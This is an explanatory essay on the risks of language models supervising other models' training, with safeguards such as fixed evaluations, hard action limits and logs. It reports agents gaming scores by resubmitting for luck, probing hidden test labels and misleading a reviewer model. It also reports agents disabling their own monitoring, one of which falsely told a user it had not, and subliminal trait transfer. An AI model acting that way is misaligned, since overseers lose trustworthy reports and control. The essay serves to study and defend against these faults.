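A supervising model's account of a learner is only as reliable as the model itself, and the model's objective is no easier to verify than the learner's. If Rao and Advani's Manager had a long record of good interventions, that record would fit equally well with a model that pursues a safe, working arm and one that pursues a high reported success rate. The two would behave differently only if the Manager could raise the reported rate by some means other than good interventions. Testing for this difference is harder than it is with the arm, because a language model reads a description of its situation and may recognise a test.

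People can still check the supervising model for particular faults. It may misread the evidence, optimise the score people use to judge it, exceed its authority, or pass its own traits and mistakes to the learner. A safeguard against one of these faults may not prevent the others.

### Misreading the evidence

A supervising model can misread results by confusing measurements, as LLMZero's proposer did with two that had similar names. It can also be misled by chance, because a search through many attempts, like Eureka's, tends to pick ones that scored well partly by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would on average be about 8 points too high.

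In an August 2026 study, Claude agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. The agents' best score for each kind came from roughly 150 attempts, and Anthropic acknowledges that this biases the score upwards. The agents outscored 28 human researchers, but each researcher submitted an idea without a chance to test and revise it.

Models seem to be getting better at deciding what to do with partial results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement of the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

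The simplest safeguard is to repeat the measurement with new random seeds before acting on it. As a further safeguard, the August study required each agent to write a short paper before training, explaining its method and the reasons for it. The system froze the text before any results came in, so the agent could not change its reasons to fit them, though it could still misread the results.

### Optimising the score that judges it

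A supervising model that works towards a score can raise it in ways people did not intend, just as a learner can hack its reward. The best evidence comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), in which nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents were scored on performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure from Burns and colleagues on which 1 means the strong model performs as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

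Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings in a forum.

The gain was real but partly specific to the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

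The agents also gamed the score in several ways:

- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and used that instead of the weak model's labels.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the point was to learn from the weak model's judgement.
- Agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
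- Agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted them, and the agents found new ways around each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

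The August study had much stronger protection. An agent handed over a trained model, and a separate evaluator tested it on questions the agent never saw. The score combined $n$ safety benchmarks, usually three to five, in a geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \frac{s_b - s_b^{\text{base}}}{1 - s_b^{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $s_b$ is the trained model's result on benchmark $b$ and $s_b^{\text{base}}$ is the untrained model's. Each fraction is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method has closed. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore cannot win by exploiting one weak benchmark. Methods that damaged general ability failed regardless of their safety score.

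Agents still tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, they built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, they tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheat, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, which is good evidence that the protections worked against the attempts that Anthropic found.

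### Exceeding its authority

People often set a supervising model's authority in words that the model has to interpret, and it may stretch an instruction to cover a situation the instruction's author never considered. OpenAI disclosed two clear examples in October 2026, although the agents involved were doing ordinary programming, not supervising a training run.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), on 3 October an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a second case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitoring to make it match a reference version, then told the user that it had not done so. Both agents had considered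 whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the task, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is building tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Nobody has published how many comparable tasks went well, so these cases do not give a failure rate.

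Long assignments probably make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. During internal use, it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long stretches of work, and that training them to remember helped. A supervising model that watches a training run for days works under similar conditions.

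A more dependable safeguard is to enforce the limits in software that the model cannot change, as Rao and Advani's checking program does. Suppose people tell a supervising model not to interrupt the robot arm's training, and a collision alarm keeps pausing the run. A model with access to the alarm might switch it off, believing that this follows the instruction. If the alarm is not among its permitted controls, the model cannot switch it off, however it interprets the instruction. The false denial also shows why people should rely on the system's records, not the model's account, to learn what a supervising model did.

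### Passing traits to the learner

Language models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, as *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. A program removes everything except the numbers from its output, and the researchers train a student model on them. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

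In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this transfer largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation is that two networks with the same initial weights respond similarly to training. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student also acquires the teacher's preference for cats.

Later studies disagree about how strict this condition is:

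- *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a model to count letters and found that the skill reached a student with the same base model but not one with a different base.
- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer without a shared base, but it was much weaker. Between copies of one small model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.
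- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers and the Llama student in a few per cent.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues also trained all the weights but still got transfer, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

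A supervising model more often scores a learner than writes its training data. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether scores alone can carry a trait. A small language model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The judge's score was the probability it gave to each list, which is less like ordinary supervision than a written verdict. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference $B$ for that animal by an amount that depends on

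$$\Delta B \propto \operatorname{Cov}\big(d(c),\,k(c)\big)$$

where $d(c)$ is the part of the score for list $c$ that comes from the judge's preference, and $k(c)$ measures how far reinforcing that list moves the student's own preference. The trait gets through if the judge happens to favour the lists that move the student.

In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the student's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by several per cent, and rarely showed in the student's answers. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers had a detectable effect in 7 of 12 further set-ups, though in some of these the student moved away from the judge's preference. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of animal preferences from judges in another model family, or from larger judges in either family. These judges'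 preferences also affected their scores, but the judges favoured different lists, so the covariance was close to zero.

A judge may pass on less of its own preferences when it gives its verdicts in words. In preliminary tests, *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) had a judge state in words which of two answers it chose. A judge that was only instructed to prefer an animal passed on no measurable preference, while one trained to have the preference passed on some of it.

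The robot arm's small control network does not meet the shared-base condition because it shares no weights with a language model. It also contains nothing that corresponds to a liking for cats or rudeness. The supervising model's ordinary mistakes can still reach it through the reward. If a model that rates videos slightly prefers slow movements, the arm will learn to move slowly without any hidden channel. People can detect this preference by comparing the model's ratings of fast and slow attempts that a fixed check counts as equally successful. For learners that are language models, choosing a judge from a different model family is a sensible extra precaution.

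### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Cheating can also pass between language models without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among agents that could read a record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated when the record contained an accepted cheat, and 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

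Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Almost all of them had seen it marked as rejected, but they had also seen that it worked. Even without a cheat to copy, one sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. This resembles OpenAI's cases, in that the agents seem to have treated a neutral statement about procedure as permission.

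Models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials and never copied an accepted cheat. The rates may not apply to other work, because the experiments used only programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it. This matters for supervising models because many of them read a history of earlier decisions. Suppose a supervising model once raised the robot arm's success rate by making the practice scenes easier, and its history lists this as a successful intervention. On the next call, the model would read about a method that works and that nobody has objected to.

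Explicit warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat appeared in the record as accepted, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated. It would therefore be sensible to remove cheats from the history that agents read and keep them in a separate log for people. Removing shared records altogether could make the agents less effective. When Anthropic removed the agents' forum in a trial on flattery, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run.

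### Who checks the checker

A second model can check a supervising model, but the second model then needs checking too. In Anthropic's August study, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code before it ran and searched the transcripts for cheating afterwards. The study's count of 39 cheats therefore includes only those that Opus 4.8 found in the work of copies of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

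Each extra checker helps only if it catches mistakes that the others miss, and language models share many of their errors. A third or fourth model would also need checking, so the chain of checks can end only at something that does not depend on a model's judgement. Five safeguards partly meet this requirement.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluation outside the model's reach | The model cannot change the test or read the answers | The test measures what people want, and its scores do not give away the answers |
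| Hard limits on actions | The model cannot use a forbidden control | There is no way round the limits, and permitted actions cannot add up to a forbidden result |
| Logged and reversible changes | People can reconstruct what happened and restore earlier settings | The model cannot alter the log, somebody reads it, and the effects can be undone |
| Checker from a different model family | Nothing for certain, but probably fewer shared traits and mistakes | The models' errors really do differ |
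| Human review of random samples | An upper limit on how common a fault is | Reviewers recognise the fault when they see it |

A fixed evaluation is the most valuable of these, but it is hard to keep intact. Wen and colleagues removed every label from the agents' workspace, but some labels still leaked through the scores. Their agents' shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the separate test data, because those data contained the same patterns. In the August study, Anthropic used a hidden benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, so it needed another test for the methods it chose. Some of the benchmarks also relied on a language model to grade the answers, so the evaluation itself depended on a model whose judgments need checking.

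Evaluation is easier for the robot arm because a simple collision check in the simulator, or a contact sensor on a real machine, has neither an objective nor a model's misconceptions.

Logs are useful only if the supervising model cannot alter or delete them. Wen and colleagues stored theirs outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident. Some errors also cannot be reversed. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitor may raise a concern only after an action is complete, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. Rolling back a policy to a checkpoint takes seconds, but it does not repair a robot that the policy has damaged.

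### How much people still review

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. People still led most of the work. The figure shows who led the work but gives little information about how thoroughly anyone checked it. It also rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends partly on the judgement of the models to which people are delegating the work.

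In the two experiments with automated researchers, people worked mostly at the beginning and the end. They chose the problems, built and tested the benchmarks, wrote the rules and decided how far to trust the results. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction helped a lot in April, but people's specific ideas did not help the agents in August.

Reviewing all 1,601 methods in the August study by hand would take one person 20 working weeks if each method took half an hour. This would cost about $120,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, compared with about $4 an hour for each agent. Reviewing a random sample of 160 of the methods that the monitor had passed would take two weeks. If the reviewers found no cheating, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 2 per cent of the passed methods involved cheating they would have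 recognised. There could still be up to about 30 undetected cases.

Models can take over some of the work of reproducing results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Repeating an experiment is relatively safe to delegate because it is easy to check whether the numbers match, but a match would not reveal that the original experiment measured the wrong thing.

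Even when people can read every intervention, as in Rao and Advani's experiments, they would need to compare the interventions with recordings of the arm. Otherwise, their main evidence of whether the interventions were right would be the supervising model's own diagnoses.
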